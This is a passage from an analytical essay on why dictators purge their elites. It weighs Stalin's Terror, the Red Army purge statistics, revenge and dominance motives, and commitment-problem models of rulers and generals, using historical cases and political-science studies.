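Elsewhere the paper gives a higher total for the mass operations, 767,397. Either way, the NKVD far exceeded the original limits of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences. In 1930 Moscow had refused to let regions exceed their limits, but in 1937 it invited them to ask for increases. The Politburo approved another 183,750 victims, and the NKVD approved 300,615 on its own authority. In Western Siberia the regional NKVD chief offered to shoot 10,924 people, and Moscow initially allowed him 5,000. By October 1938 the region had sentenced almost 14,000 to death. Officials had good reason to ask for higher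 limits, since anyone who seemed slow to find enemies could be suspected of being an enemy.

Gregory and colleagues think the quality of information explains much of the difference between the campaigns. Local people could recognise a kulak by his land and livestock. The 1937 order targeted vaguer groups, such as "socially dangerous elements", so the police were bound to arrest many harmless people, and the leaders accepted this. Yezhov told his officials that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to get away. Stalin said that reports of failings were worth having even if only 5% were true, though in the version Khlevniuk quotes, he was talking about what citizens should report, not whom to shoot.

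There is therefore good evidence that leaders knowingly accepted the killing of innocent people. The model's fit with the three campaigns is weaker evidence, because the researchers had only three cases and had to set three quantities by judgement. They judge that Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which on its own should have meant fewer killings, so they have to argue that more enemies and worse information outweighed his greater security. They claim only that the history is consistent with the model.

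One of their figures doesn't fit the model. In a variant of the model, the police arrest people at random and convict those they label as enemies, so worse information raises the share they convict. The police executed or imprisoned about a third of those they arrested in 1930 and 85% in 1937. The variant predicts a rise, but it can't produce a conviction rate above 50% as long as enemies are a minority and the labels are right more often than not. A rate of 85% suggests that the police were hardly sorting suspects at all, rather than sorting them poorly.

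The national operations raise a similar problem. Gregory and his co-authors rate the information behind them as extremely good, because internal passports recorded nationality. But the labels in the model are supposed to track hostility, which a passport doesn't record. The police didn't even identify nationality reliably. Of the 4,142 people they arrested in the Perm region in the operation against Germans, only 390 were German.

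The researchers acknowledge that the model includes no conflict of interest between Stalin and his police, so it can't explain why the NKVD overshot its limits. Part of the reason may be that prisoners under torture named accomplices, who named others in turn. The researchers also acknowledge that the model leaves out the effect of repression on the number of enemies. Killing people may frighten the survivors into obedience or turn them against the regime, and Stalin's secrecy suggests that he worried about the second. According to the researchers, many of the embittered enemies of 1937 were peasants whom the regime had deported a few years earlier. A calculating ruler who looked far enough ahead would have counted them against the 1930 campaign.

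The model takes Stalin's view of who was an enemy as given, which is its most important omission for the replacement test. Gregory and colleagues say they can't imagine many of the victims posing even a future threat, but that economists have to accept the dictator's perception. Barnett's objection to calling Stalin rational therefore applies to this model too, since a calm ruler might never have seen those people as enemies.

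### The purge of the generals

The purge of the Red Army is a better test, because its victims commanded troops and some could have taken part in a coup. Zakharov and Sonin collected biographies of the officers who held general-grade ranks at the end of 1936. Their abstract mentions 1,863 officers, but they analyze the 1,844 who were still alive when the main wave of arrests began in May 1937. The regime executed at least 780 of them.

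They count an officer as repressed if the regime executed or imprisoned him after a conviction, or if he died in custody before trial. Officers the police arrested and later released count as not repressed. The percentages below leave out 127 officers whose fate is unknown.

| Rank | Officers | Repressed | Share of known fates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Army commander | 35 | 31 | 91% |
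| Corps commander | 113 | 97 | 87% |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 62% |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 50% |

Apart from the five marshals, an officer's risk of being purged rose steeply with rank. This suggests the terror wasn't purely random, but it is little evidence of Stalin's motive, since senior officers would have seemed the most dangerous to him whether he was calculating, misinformed or ill.

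To separate the explanations, Zakharov and Sonin distinguish two kinds of purge. A preventive purge starts without knowledge of any particular plot and aims to lower the chance that one forms. An informed purge starts from a known or suspected plotter and follows his connections. They illustrate the difference with a dictator who can arrest four of 12 generals, each of whom has ties to four others.

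After the arrests, one of the 12 generals, picked at random, tries to lead a coup. If the dictator has arrested him, the coup fails. Otherwise, each tie between the remaining generals becomes active with some fixed probability, and every general connected to the leader by active ties, directly or through others, joins him. The coup succeeds if enough of them join. Arresting a general therefore removes a possible leader and breaks the chains of ties that run through him.

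Zakharov and Sonin argue that a dictator who knows nothing about who is plotting should spread his arrests evenly. In their example of twelve generals with four ties each, he should arrest every third general. No victim then has a tie to another victim, and each survivor loses two of his four contacts on average. (They say one, but the four victims have sixteen ties, all to the eight survivors, which makes two each.) A dictator who knows one plotter should arrest that man and the generals around him, so every victim has at least one tie to another victim. In real data, an officer's fate should therefore be strongly related to the fates of the men he served with if the purge was informed, and only weakly related if it was preventive.

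They claim that even spacing is best in any symmetric network of this kind, which seems too strong. Suppose the 12 generals sit in a circle, each tied to the two nearest men on each side, and a coup needs five connected men. If the dictator purges every third man, the other eight are still connected and could all join. If he purges two adjacent men and the two sitting opposite them, he leaves two separate groups of four, each too small for a coup. A preventive purge could therefore show some clustering, though not around a suspect.

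In the actual purge, repression clustered very little among officers who had served together. Zakharov and Sonin used service records to identify more than 6,700 pairs of officers and their immediate superiors. The correlation between an officer's repression and that of his superiors or subordinates never exceeded 0.043, or 0.057 when they gave more weight to longer relationships. Officers who had served under Tukhachevsky or his co-defendants were about five percentage points more likely to be repressed than comparable officers, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Their risk of arrest was slightly higher in the second quarter of 1937, when the police were building the Tukhachevsky case, but not afterwards.

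Connections had some effect. An officer's risk of arrest on any given day was about 28% higher if a current or former commander had already been arrested. The arrest of a subordinate made no difference. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, whose old comrades included Stalin's loyal defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to suffer repression.

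Belonging to a suspect category mattered more. Officers who had visited Germany on official business, as many had when the two armies were cooperating, were about 13 percentage points more likely to be repressed. With other characteristics at their averages, the risk was 90% for ethnic Latvians and 53% for ethnic Russians.

### What an even spread can prove

If Stalin had simply been reacting to a plot he believed Tukhachevsky was leading, Tukhachevsky's former subordinates should have been in much more danger than other generals, but after the first few weeks they weren't. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the misread-intelligence account, in which a false report about one conspiracy set off the arrests. The historian Robert Conquest thought German intelligence might have framed Tukhachevsky with leaked documents. Even if it did, that doesn't explain why the police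 arrested so many generals who had no particular connection with him.

The evidence doesn't rule out a broader version of that account. Stalin may have believed in a conspiracy that didn't follow the army's chain of command, in which foreign agents recruited officers one at a time. Officers who had been to Germany were in more danger, which fits that belief. Zakharov and Sonin mainly measure who served under whom, but plotters might instead be friends, neighbours or classmates. Soviet officers also changed posts constantly, and an officer typically served under the same superior for ten months. After a few years, most generals would have served with somebody whom the police later arrested, which makes any cluster harder to see.

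Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive, and they are probably right in the sense that it didn't follow one known plot. But a calculating ruler who can't tell which of his generals might turn on him would spread his arrests evenly across the army, and so would a ruler who is convinced that all of them already have. The network model can't distinguish between the two, because it describes how to choose victims and not how the ruler came to think he needed so many.

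The order of the arrests is more helpful. Military prosecutors and judges had the formal power to obstruct the NKVD but were relatively safe until the second half of 1938, when arrests among them rose sharply. Zakharov and Sonin suggest that the NKVD needed their cooperation at first but not later. Army doctors, who commanded nobody, were safer than regular officers. Latvian officers ran no special risk until the last quarter of 1937, when the national operation against Latvians began. Undirected suspicion wouldn't produce this pattern. Stalin may still have been ill, since a paranoid man can plan, but somebody was clearly considering who was dangerous and who was still useful.

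Zakharov and Sonin think Stalin personally chose many of the most senior victims and left most of the rest to the NKVD, which worked from broad criteria he had set. Some of the pattern among brigade commanders may therefore reflect what was easiest for the police. For example, Ukrainian, Jewish and Belarusian officers were at higher risk than Russians, possibly because an investigator could more easily accuse them of belonging to a nationalist group.

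### Age, ability and the army of 1941

Younger generals were in much more danger than older ones of the same rank. With other characteristics at their averages, a 40-year-old had a 66% chance of repression, compared with 38% for a 60-year-old. Zakharov and Sonin read this as evidence that Stalin deliberately removed his most competent officers. If promotion depends on both ability and years of service, a 40-year-old who has reached the same rank as a 60-year-old has probably risen on ability.

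There are other explanations, one of which the paper mentions. Younger men take more risks and have been prominent in many revolts, so a ruler might fear them even if they were mediocre. A 40-year-old also has more years left to cause trouble. And a man may rise quickly because he has a powerful patron, in which case his youth is a sign of patronage rather than ability.

The claim that Stalin specifically targeted the most competent officers rests mostly on evidence about age, since more direct measures of ability give it only weak support. Officers who had higher military education by 1923 were eight or nine percentage points more likely to be repressed, and those who had reached the rank of major or above in the tsar's army were 12 to 14 points more likely, but neither result is firmly distinguishable from chance. Early holders of the Order of the Red Banner, then the only Soviet military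 decoration, were if anything slightly less likely to be repressed.

Among 1,107 men who were generals when Germany invaded in June 1941, a general ten years younger than another was 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to be promoted by 1945. Zakharov and Sonin infer that the purge had removed the kind of officer who later proved most valuable to the army. But wartime promotion may reward stamina as well as skill, and the comparison covers only generals serving in 1941, so it doesn't compare the officers killed in the purge with the men who replaced them. Zakharov and Sonin call the evidence "admittedly correlational", but they state their conclusion more confidently than that.

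Other evidence of damage doesn't depend on age. They cite figures showing that the army discharged 24,000 officers in 1937 and 1938 and never reinstated them. Khlevniuk's *Stalin* describes how the leadership had to bring back commanders it had arrested or dismissed, and how fighting against Japan at Lake Khasan in 1938 exposed serious weaknesses in the army. The purge also produced at least one real traitor. Genrikh Liushkov, the NKVD chief in the Far East, expected to be purged next, so he crossed into Manchuria in June 1938 and told the Japanese what he knew about Soviet troops.

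Whether the purge was a mistake by Stalin's own standards depends on two risks, and nobody can measure either. He could lose power in a war because his own officers turned on him, or because the enemy won. If the purge cut the risk of a wartime coup by ten percentage points, it was worthwhile for him only if it raised the risk of defeat by less than ten. The purge seems unlikely to have met that condition. Harrison finds no serious domestic opposition in 1937, so there was little coup risk to remove, and the purge weakened the army that had to stop the invasion.

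Stalin's defenders can reply that he kept power even in 1941. Gregory and colleagues cite a biographer's report that Stalin expected his colleagues to dismiss him after the first defeats, and they didn't. Molotov might have credited the Terror for that. But those defeats had put Stalin in danger, and if the purge helped cause them, it deserves little credit for his staying in power.

A calm ruler with Stalin's fears might still have removed many of these generals, but it is much harder to see why he would have shot so many. He was preparing for a war in which he would need experienced commanders, and he couldn't be sure who was disloyal. An imprisoned officer is of little use to plotters, and the ruler can release him if he is needed later. The police arrested and later released at least 117 of the generals in Zakharov and Sonin's data, and at least 95 of those released returned to the army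 and served in the Second World War.

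## Vengeance and status as reasons to purge

Hatred might explain why Stalin shot so many generals he could have kept in prison. Vengeance means punishing someone for a past wrong as an end in itself. Deterrence also responds to a past wrong, but it is meant to change how people behave later, as when a ruler hangs one plotter so that others won't plot.

When the victims of a purge are guilty, it is hard to tell which motive was behind it. In April 1984, members of Cameroon's Republican Guard, unhappy about cuts to their numbers, took up arms against President Paul Biya and lost. Biya disbanded the guard, and the regime executed most of the defecting officers or gave them long prison sentences. Anger could explain these punishments, but so could a calculated decision to frighten other officers or to get rid of these ones.

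The motives come apart in less ordinary cases.

| | Vengeance | Deterrence | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim have done something? | Yes, in the ruler's eyes | Other people must think so | No |
| Must other people learn of the punishment? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the victim still be dangerous? | No | No | Yes |

The clearest sign of vengeance would be the secret killing of a harmless old enemy. A ruler who secretly poisons a man already dying in a foreign hospital gains no safety and frightens no one. But historians have no evidence of such a killing if the ruler manages to keep it secret.

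### Why it can pay to be vengeful

A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Harrison points out that a dictator who imprisons an official has to pay the guards, and a dictator who shoots an official loses his services permanently. Officials can work this out, and if they know that the dictator weighs gains and losses exactly, they can cheat him up to the point where punishing them would hurt him as much as the cheating does.

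Suppose a ruler has 20 provincial governors, and jailing one of them costs him 10 units. If he weighs each theft on its own against that cost, every governor can safely steal 9 units a year, and he loses 180. Now suppose theft enrages him so much that he jails the thief whatever it costs. If the governors know this, they stop stealing, and he never has to jail anyone.

The psychologists Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak have argued that revenge evolved because it discouraged people from harming the avenger again. On this view, a vengeful person doesn't have to think about the future, because his anger about past harm teaches others not to provoke him. The economist Robert Frank explained some apparently irrational emotions in a similar way.

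An agent without emotions could get much of the same benefit by building a reputation for punishing theft. If it jails the first thief, and the other 19 governors conclude that it would do the same to them, it pays 10 and saves 171 in the first year alone. It would therefore carry out many costly punishments in public. Unlike a vengeful ruler, it would stop when the reputation was no longer useful, for instance if it was about to retire or nobody would learn of the punishment.

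Harrison thinks that a reputation for cruelty and caprice helps a dictator, and compares the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a reputation for preferring death to defeat has an advantage. But the advantage disappears if the other driver has nothing to lose. A brutal ruler can put his subordinates in that position, because a general who expects to be shot whatever he does may as well attempt a coup.

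The same problem affects the choice of victims. Harrison cites Robert Conquest's view that terror needs to strike partly at random. Random terror may stop people trusting one another enough to conspire, but it is a poor deterrent, because deterrence depends on how much safer a loyal person is than a disloyal one. If a plotter has a 60% chance of arrest and a loyal officer has a 10% chance, plotting adds 50 percentage points of risk. If a random purge raises those chances to 70% and 50%, plotting adds only 20 points, so the loyal officer is much more frightened but has less reason to stay loyal.

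A reputation for cruelty is also hard to maintain. *Tenure through Tyranny?*, a study of 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006, concludes that leaders are more vulnerable to coups when they appear to repress a challenge less harshly than people would normally expect. The challenges came from dissidents, not ministers, but potential plotters evidently noticed how leaders responded. If plotters base their expectations partly on a ruler's own record, a brutal ruler who shows mercy once may look weak where a gentler one would not. A calm agent who inherited a brutal regime would then have a reason to keep it brutal.

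### Who loses his post after a failed coup

A failed coup gives a ruler a reason to want revenge and an opportunity to get rid of potential rivals. We would expect a ruler who wants revenge to punish the plotters, and one who wants to get rid of rivals to punish the most powerful people around him, guilty or not.

Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2022), in *The Morning After*, used records of more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies to test what happens to ministers after a failed coup. Their summary, The Journal of Politics Blog's *The Morning After*, reports that dictators replace an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet in the following year. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, repeated the analysis with other software and statistical methods. They also estimated the effect of other crises, to check whether cabinets simply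 change whenever a country is in trouble. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of the cabinet replaced.

| Event | Comparing years in the same country | Comparing years under the same ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Failed coup | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Nonviolent mass campaign | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| Interstate war | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Civil war | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Military dispute | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Only the two figures for failed coups and the first figure for mass campaigns are clearly distinguishable from zero. The second column is more useful here, because a ruler's temperament presumably changes little from year to year. That column counts against the idea that bad-tempered rulers both provoke coups and sack many ministers, without either causing the other. It doesn't rule out revenge, since even a calm ruler may be furious after an attempt to overthrow him.

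Failed coups have a real but modest effect on a dictator's cabinet. In the models that include elections, an election year changes the cabinet about as much. Oswald and colleagues judge the original findings robust, although the effect of failed coups was no longer statistically significant in one model that combined all the original controls with measures of coup-proofing. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one reproduction of Bokobza and colleagues' study, labelled "mixed".

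Oswald and colleagues also replaced actual coup attempts with an estimate of coup risk, based on factors such as how recently the country had experienced one. Comparing years under the same ruler, they found no significant link between this risk and cabinet changes. So an actual attempt seems to matter in a way that a high risk of one does not. An attempt can anger the ruler, but it can also show him who is disloyal and leave his opponents in disarray, both of which would matter to a calm ruler.

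The ministers most at risk were vice presidents, deputy prime ministers and those in charge of defence or foreign affairs, especially if they were new or came from outside the ruler's party. Loyal veterans with minor portfolios were no more likely than usual to lose their posts. This looks more like calculation than rage, but it isn't decisive, because rank, portfolio, experience and party don't establish who was guilty. A defence minister is more likely than a fisheries minister to have joined a plot, so a ruler taking revenge on plotters would also purge defence ministers more often.

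Signs of loyalty also mattered more than the importance of the post. This counts against the simplest kind of opportunism, because a ruler who took the chance to remove every powerful minister would not have spared the loyal ones. The error-cost rule fits better, since a minister's record affects the probability that he is a plotter, and his post affects how much harm he could do.

Purges after successful coups also help test whether revenge is the motive. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga studied military purges under 438 dictators and argues that both successful and failed coups give a dictator an opening to purge, because they leave the elite temporarily less able to coordinate. In Iraq, President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Mahdi Ammash, two of the officers who had helped him seize power. Al-Tikriti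 went into exile, where an assassin killed him, and Ammash became an ambassador. Since both men had supported al-Bakr's takeover, revenge for a coup attempt can't explain why he wanted them gone.

Revenge may still affect how harsh a purge is. Bokobza and colleagues' measure would not show this, because it counts a minister as removed whether the ruler pensions him off or has him shot. Mengistu Haile Mariam carried out a large purge of the Derg, Ethiopia's ruling military council, after a failed coup in the 1970s. But Good Authority's *After Guinea-Bissau's failed coup attempt, expect the government to reshuffle political elites* argues that mass purges may be the exception, and that rulers often dilute the power of possible challengers by bringing in officials from the periphery. Diluting their power would do little to satisfy a ruler who wanted revenge.

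### Whether harsh punishment keeps a ruler in office

If harsher purges kept rulers in power longer, a calm ruler would have a reason to be harsh. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, measured how severely leaders punished people after surviving a coup attempt. Authoritarian leaders who purged more severely tended to have longer tenures. Democratic leaders gained no advantage from purging, and changes in military spending did not lengthen tenure for either group.

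The finding fits both deterrence and prevention, since a severe purge also removes more rivals. But strong rulers may simply be the ones who can carry out severe purges. Suppose there are equal numbers of strong and weak rulers, and that strong rulers last 12 more years and weak rulers 4, whatever they do. If three quarters of the strong rulers and a quarter of the weak ones purge severely, the severe group will last 10 years on average and the mild group 6, even though severity has no effect.

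In theory, a ruler may also have reason to punish more people than seems sensible. Harrison explains an argument of Wintrobe's in which each subject decides whether to be loyal and, if not, whether to oppose the ruler or keep quiet. A ruler who has won as much loyalty as he can may still have too many active opponents. Suppose moderate repression gives him 70 loyal officers, 20 passive ones and 10 plotters, while harsher repression gives him 60, 38 and 2. He may well choose the second, even though it leaves him with ten fewer loyal officers. So a purge that damages loyalty is not, by itself, evidence that the ruler has lost his temper.

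### Making colleagues share the guilt

Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in July 1979 and within days gathered the leading members of the ruling Ba'ath Party in a hall, with cameras filming. Muhyi Abd al-Hussein Mashhadi, a senior official whom Saddam had already arrested, confessed to a Syrian-backed plot. Guards led dozens of men out as their names were read out, while the others shouted their loyalty to Saddam. The regime executed about twenty of the accused, and Saddam made other party members serve in the firing squads.

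A confession from a prisoner in Saddam's custody is poor evidence of a plot, but the staging makes sense even if there was no plot, because it showed everyone in the hall, and everyone who later saw the film, that they could be next. Saddam would not have needed an audience if he had only wanted his enemies dead.

The firing squads had a different use. A man who has shot his colleagues can't easily join the opposition later, because the victims' friends and relatives have a grievance against him as well as the ruler. His safety then depends on the regime's survival. An unemotional agent could see the value of implicating people this way, and might even prefer it to an oath of loyalty, which is easy to break.

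Revenge may have influenced who was on the list, since Mashhadi had reportedly objected to Saddam's takeover. But his objection also suggested that he might resist again, so we can't tell from his inclusion whether Saddam wanted revenge, wanted to prevent further resistance, or both.

### Wanting power and wanting rank

Rulers may also purge because they can't bear to be outshone. This is a dominance motive, a desire to rank above others for its own sake. A ruler can want power without this motive, because power also lets him carry out land reform, pay his supporters and stay alive.

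The difference matters because standing is relative. Suppose a ruler has 60 units of influence and his minister has 40, and a new policy would raise them to 80 and 100. The policy would benefit a ruler who wants influence for what he can do with it. But a ruler who wants to come first would be worse off, even though he could get more done, because the minister's success itself lowers his standing.

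A calm ruler might still reject the policy, because a minister with 100 units could overthrow him. To separate status from security as a motive, we need a rival who excels at something harmless. If Nero had banished a man for playing the lyre better than he did, concern for the empire's security would be an unlikely explanation.

Maner and Case (2016), in *Dominance and Prestige*, argue that people evolved to want high rank because it gave our ancestors more food, more mates and more control over their lives. They say people pursue rank either through dominance, using intimidation, coercion and control of the group's resources, or through prestige, earning admiration by showing useful skills.

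They also describe how an alpha male chimpanzee charges at two subordinates who are grooming each other and drives them apart, which makes it harder for them to form an alliance against him. A dictator who keeps his generals from meeting is doing much the same thing. The chimpanzee presumably doesn't reason about coups, so a drive can produce this behavior without much calculation, though a ruler calculating how to keep power would also choose it.

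### How leaders treat able subordinates

Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, tested whether leaders would undermine talented members of their own groups. They told some participants that they would lead a group, evaluate its members and decide how much to pay them. Some of these leaders held the position securely, while others learned that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In a third condition, the members were equals and split the payment evenly. The experimenter then mentioned casually that one member was especially good at the task.

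In one experiment the group had to build a puzzle, and the leader could make the skilled member the director, the builder or the timekeeper, who only held a stopwatch. In another, the leader could send away either the skilled member or an inept one. In a third, the leader had clues that would help the group and decided how many to share.

Most leaders did what was best for the group. The exceptions were leaders who scored high on dominance motivation and held insecure positions. They made the skilled member the timekeeper, sent him away while keeping the inept one, and withheld most of the best clues. Even highly dominant leaders acted in the group's interest when their position was secure. Leaders who mainly wanted admiration shared their information and gave the skilled member an influential role.

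The clearest measure of the effect's size comes from a follow-up that Maner and Case describe, in which leaders arranged the chairs at a workstation. Insecure leaders with high dominance motivation placed their chairs about 5 inches from a skilled subordinate, compared with about 25 inches in a group of equals. *On keeping your enemies close* interprets this closeness as a way to watch and control a threatening colleague. Other follow-ups found that such leaders limited a skilled member's messages to the rest of the group, or put him in a room by himself. The same team ran these studies using similar designs, so they are weaker support than independent replications.

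In these experiments, the effect needed both the dominance motive and the threat. A ruler without that motive might still purge able subordinates, because he has more to lose than the participants did. A participant who lost the leadership lost only a temporary role and some say over the payments, and hardly anyone would sabotage a group to keep those unless he enjoyed being in charge. A dictator who loses his position may lose his life, so he has a strong reason to fear an able general even if he takes no pleasure in giving orders.

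The measure of dominance motivation has limits too. People rate whether they agree with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going", which could appeal to someone who wants to rank above others or to someone who just likes organising things. The researchers could assign people to an insecure position but couldn't assign them a level of dominance motivation, so people who score high may also differ in other ways, such as being more suspicious.

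Maner and Mead found that leaders stopped undermining their subordinates when their group was competing against a rival group. If rulers behaved like that, Stalin should have spared the Red Army's ablest commanders as the danger of war grew. Instead, the Terror grew with the danger, which suggests that jealousy of talented officers was not the main reason for it. This is a large extrapolation from a laboratory result, though.

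### When a slight is the reason and when it is a pretext

Rulers sometimes say openly that a victim insulted them. In December 2013 North Korea executed Jang Song-thaek, the uncle by marriage of its leader, Kim Jong Un. The state news agency accused him of plotting a coup, selling the country's resources too cheaply, and clapping half-heartedly when Kim received a senior military post.

The clapping is so petty that it can be read as either the real reason or an obvious pretext. Kim received that post in 2010, about three years before Jang died. The delay is some evidence of a pretext, since a man enraged by an insult would probably have acted sooner if he could. But Kim became leader only at the end of 2011, and he may have held the grudge until he was strong enough to act on it.

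A better test would be how Kim treated other people who clapped half-heartedly. If he punished them whether or not they had any power, wounded pride would be a good explanation. If he punished only powerful men, the applause was probably an excuse. The published charges can't settle this, because the regime wrote them for an audience and had good reason to list as many as it could.

A third possibility is that the slight would matter even to a ruler without pride. When fear makes everyone else clap hard, a man who dares to clap feebly may think he is too powerful to punish, and other officials can see that he thinks so. An agent without emotions would not feel insulted, but it might still conclude that Jang was dangerous.

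### What an unemotional ruler would still do

Much of what looks like vengeance passes the replacement test, because an agent without anger would also punish real plotters in public if that deterred others, and it might make its officials take part. But it would have no reason to hunt down a harmless enemy in secret, or to keep hurting a man once his suffering no longer served as a warning.

Less of the dominance motive would remain in an unemotional ruler. It would not mind a subordinate's success in itself, and would welcome a brilliant minister who could never threaten it, but it would still worry about one who could. Since the most capable subordinates are often the most dangerous, it might demote many of the same people a jealous ruler would, but spare those with harmless talents, such as playing the lyre.

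A ruler with no desire for revenge could even be more inclined to purge in advance. A vengeful ruler can leave a general of doubtful loyalty in command, because the general knows he will be punished if he rebels and fails. An unemotional ruler's threats deter less if everyone expects it to forgive whenever punishment would do it more harm than good. Unless it can build a reputation for carrying out its threats, it has more reason to remove the general before he does anything wrong.

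## The incentives that face any ruler who can be overthrown

A ruler has a reason to remove even an innocent general if four conditions hold: the general and his allies could overthrow him, the ruler would suffer greatly if he lost office, he can't tell whether the general is loyal, and nobody can make either man keep a promise to the other. Most dictators face all four conditions, whatever their temperament.

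### What a ruler can lose

Dictators are right to see their own officers and officials as the main danger. *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* (Bove and Rivera, 2015) reports that coups triggered 102 of the 201 breakdowns of autocratic regimes between 1950 and 2004. In a review article, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke the regime's own rules or conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. *Purging Militaries*, which introduces a dataset on purges, reports that about three-quarters of dictators who lose power lose it to a coup. This higher figure is compatible with the others only if it leaves out rulers who died in office or handed over power according to the rules.

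A violent change of leader doesn't always kill the leader, since the dead may be his guards. Revolutionaries did shoot Nicholas II of Russia with his family, and an Iraqi court had Saddam Hussein hanged. But other rulers go into exile and can return to power. Milton Obote of Uganda, Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan and João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau all lost power after moving against a general, went into exile, and later returned and governed again. They are hardly a representative sample, but cases like theirs give a new ruler a reason to kill the old one, even without a grudge. A ruler who understands this has to expect that his own successor will too.

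### Why the ruler and the general can't make a deal

The ruler can't find out whether the general is loyal by asking him, because a disloyal general would give the same answer as a loyal one. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* makes this point about states. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have issued the same warning if it had intended to back down.

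A signal is informative only if a liar would be less willing to send it. A loyal general could prove his loyalty by sending his best regiments to a distant border, which a plotter would hate to do. But the loyal general would then have no protection if the ruler turned on him anyway.

A ruler who could read the general's mind might still purge him because of a commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from a deal but one cannot bind itself to keep it later. Suppose that holding power is worth 100 units. The general is too weak to act this year, but next year he will command more troops and could win a coup with probability 0.6. He would lose 10 units in any attempt, so an attempt would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units to him, and he will demand 50 for leaving the ruler in place. The ruler would lose 20 units by purging him today.

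| Outcome | Ruler gets | General gets |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler purges the general today | 80 | 0 |
| The ruler waits, and the general demands his share | 50 | 50 |
| They agree on a smaller share, and both keep to it | 90 | 10 |

Both men prefer the agreement to the purge, and the general would promise today to be content with 10. But next year he will be able to get 50, and no court can hold him to his promise. The ruler knows this, so he purges the general, who ends up with nothing even though he may have been sincere.

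*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyses this kind of failure in wars between states. (Robert Powell is not the Powell who helps maintain the list of coups.) Because fighting is destructive, both sides would always prefer some division of the spoils to a fight. They may still fight if a large, rapid shift in power between them is coming. In the example, if the general's chance of winning next year were only 0.25, he would demand 15, and the ruler would keep 85 by waiting, compared with 80 from a purge. The ruler purges only if he expects the general's chance to rise above 0.3.

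Powell connects three situations that scholars had treated separately, and each can also arise between a ruler and a general. A state may start a preventive war against a rising neighbour, as a ruler may purge a general who is gaining power. It may attack because whoever strikes first has the advantage, as a general might if he heard that the ruler planned to dismiss him. Or it may refuse a small concession because granting it would make its opponent stronger in the next dispute, as a ruler might refuse a general command of the armoured division outside the capital.

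Another reason to fight, according to Powell, is that guarding against an enemy can cost more than getting rid of him. If a ruler spends 3 units a year guarding against one general, he will have spent 21 after seven years, more than the 20 a purge would have cost.

This example differs from the error-cost rule because nobody in it is mistaken about anything. Under that rule, a good investigation saved most of the innocent officers by clearing them, but proving the general innocent wouldn't save him, because the danger comes from what he will be able to do next year. More information can even make conflict more likely. In Powell's account, Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

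The general's demand of 50 is the least he would accept. If he could set the terms, he could demand as much as the ruler would give up to avoid a coup. A ruler who fights has a 40% chance of keeping 100, so he would concede up to 60. If he also expects to be shot when he loses, and values that at −100, fighting is worth −20 to him and he would concede everything. The worse the fate of a fallen ruler, the more a strong general can extract, and the more reason the ruler has to act while the general is weak.

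The ruler also can't assure his allies that he will be satisfied with his present share of power, because once he has weakened them he can take more. In Svolik's model of power-sharing, a dictatorship can remain contested, meaning the allies can still remove the ruler, or become established, meaning he has accumulated too much power for them to do so. The prospect of becoming established makes the early struggle fiercer, since a ruler who gets through it may be safe for decades. Councils, parties and parliaments can make power-sharing more stable, as Boix and Svolik argue, but only while the allies can punish a ruler who ignores them.

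### Why a frightened ruler may have to wait

The example assumes that the general can't resist the purge, but a real general may have troops outside the palace. In 1971 Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, but most of the army still supported Amin, and he overthrew Obote. In October 1999 Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad and would find it harder to respond. The army refused to obey the new chief Sharif had appointed, and arrested both men within 17 hours.

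A purge can therefore cause the coup it was supposed to prevent. Some scholars answer that rulers avoid this by weakening their allies secretly. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that purges are usually public, often deliberately, because the ruler wants other officers to see what happens to the disloyal. She asks when a ruler could purge openly and survive. (The paper grew out of her dissertation, written under the name Koga.)

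Her model has two periods. In the first, the ruler chooses how large a purge to carry out, and the officers, who can see it, either launch a coup or wait. A coup now would succeed with probability *p*₁. If they wait, they will have a chance of *p*₂ later, but a purge of size *c* will by then have reduced it to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The purge works with a delay because dismissed officers keep their friends and followers for a while, as Musharraf did. The officers wait as long as their chance is no better now than it will be later, which means that the largest purge they will tolerate is

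*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

In the second period, the ruler offers the officers a share of power just large enough that they would gain nothing by attempting a coup. Suppose power is worth 100, a coup destroys a tenth of that, and without a purge the officers would have a 60% chance of succeeding in a coup in the second period. The ruler would then have to offer them 0.6 × 90 = 54.

| Chance of a successful coup now | Largest purge the officers tolerate (*c*) | Chance later, after the purge | Share the ruler must offer | What the purge saves him |
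|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 20% | 18 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 50% | 45 | 9 |
| 70% | none; they strike now | n/a | n/a | n/a |

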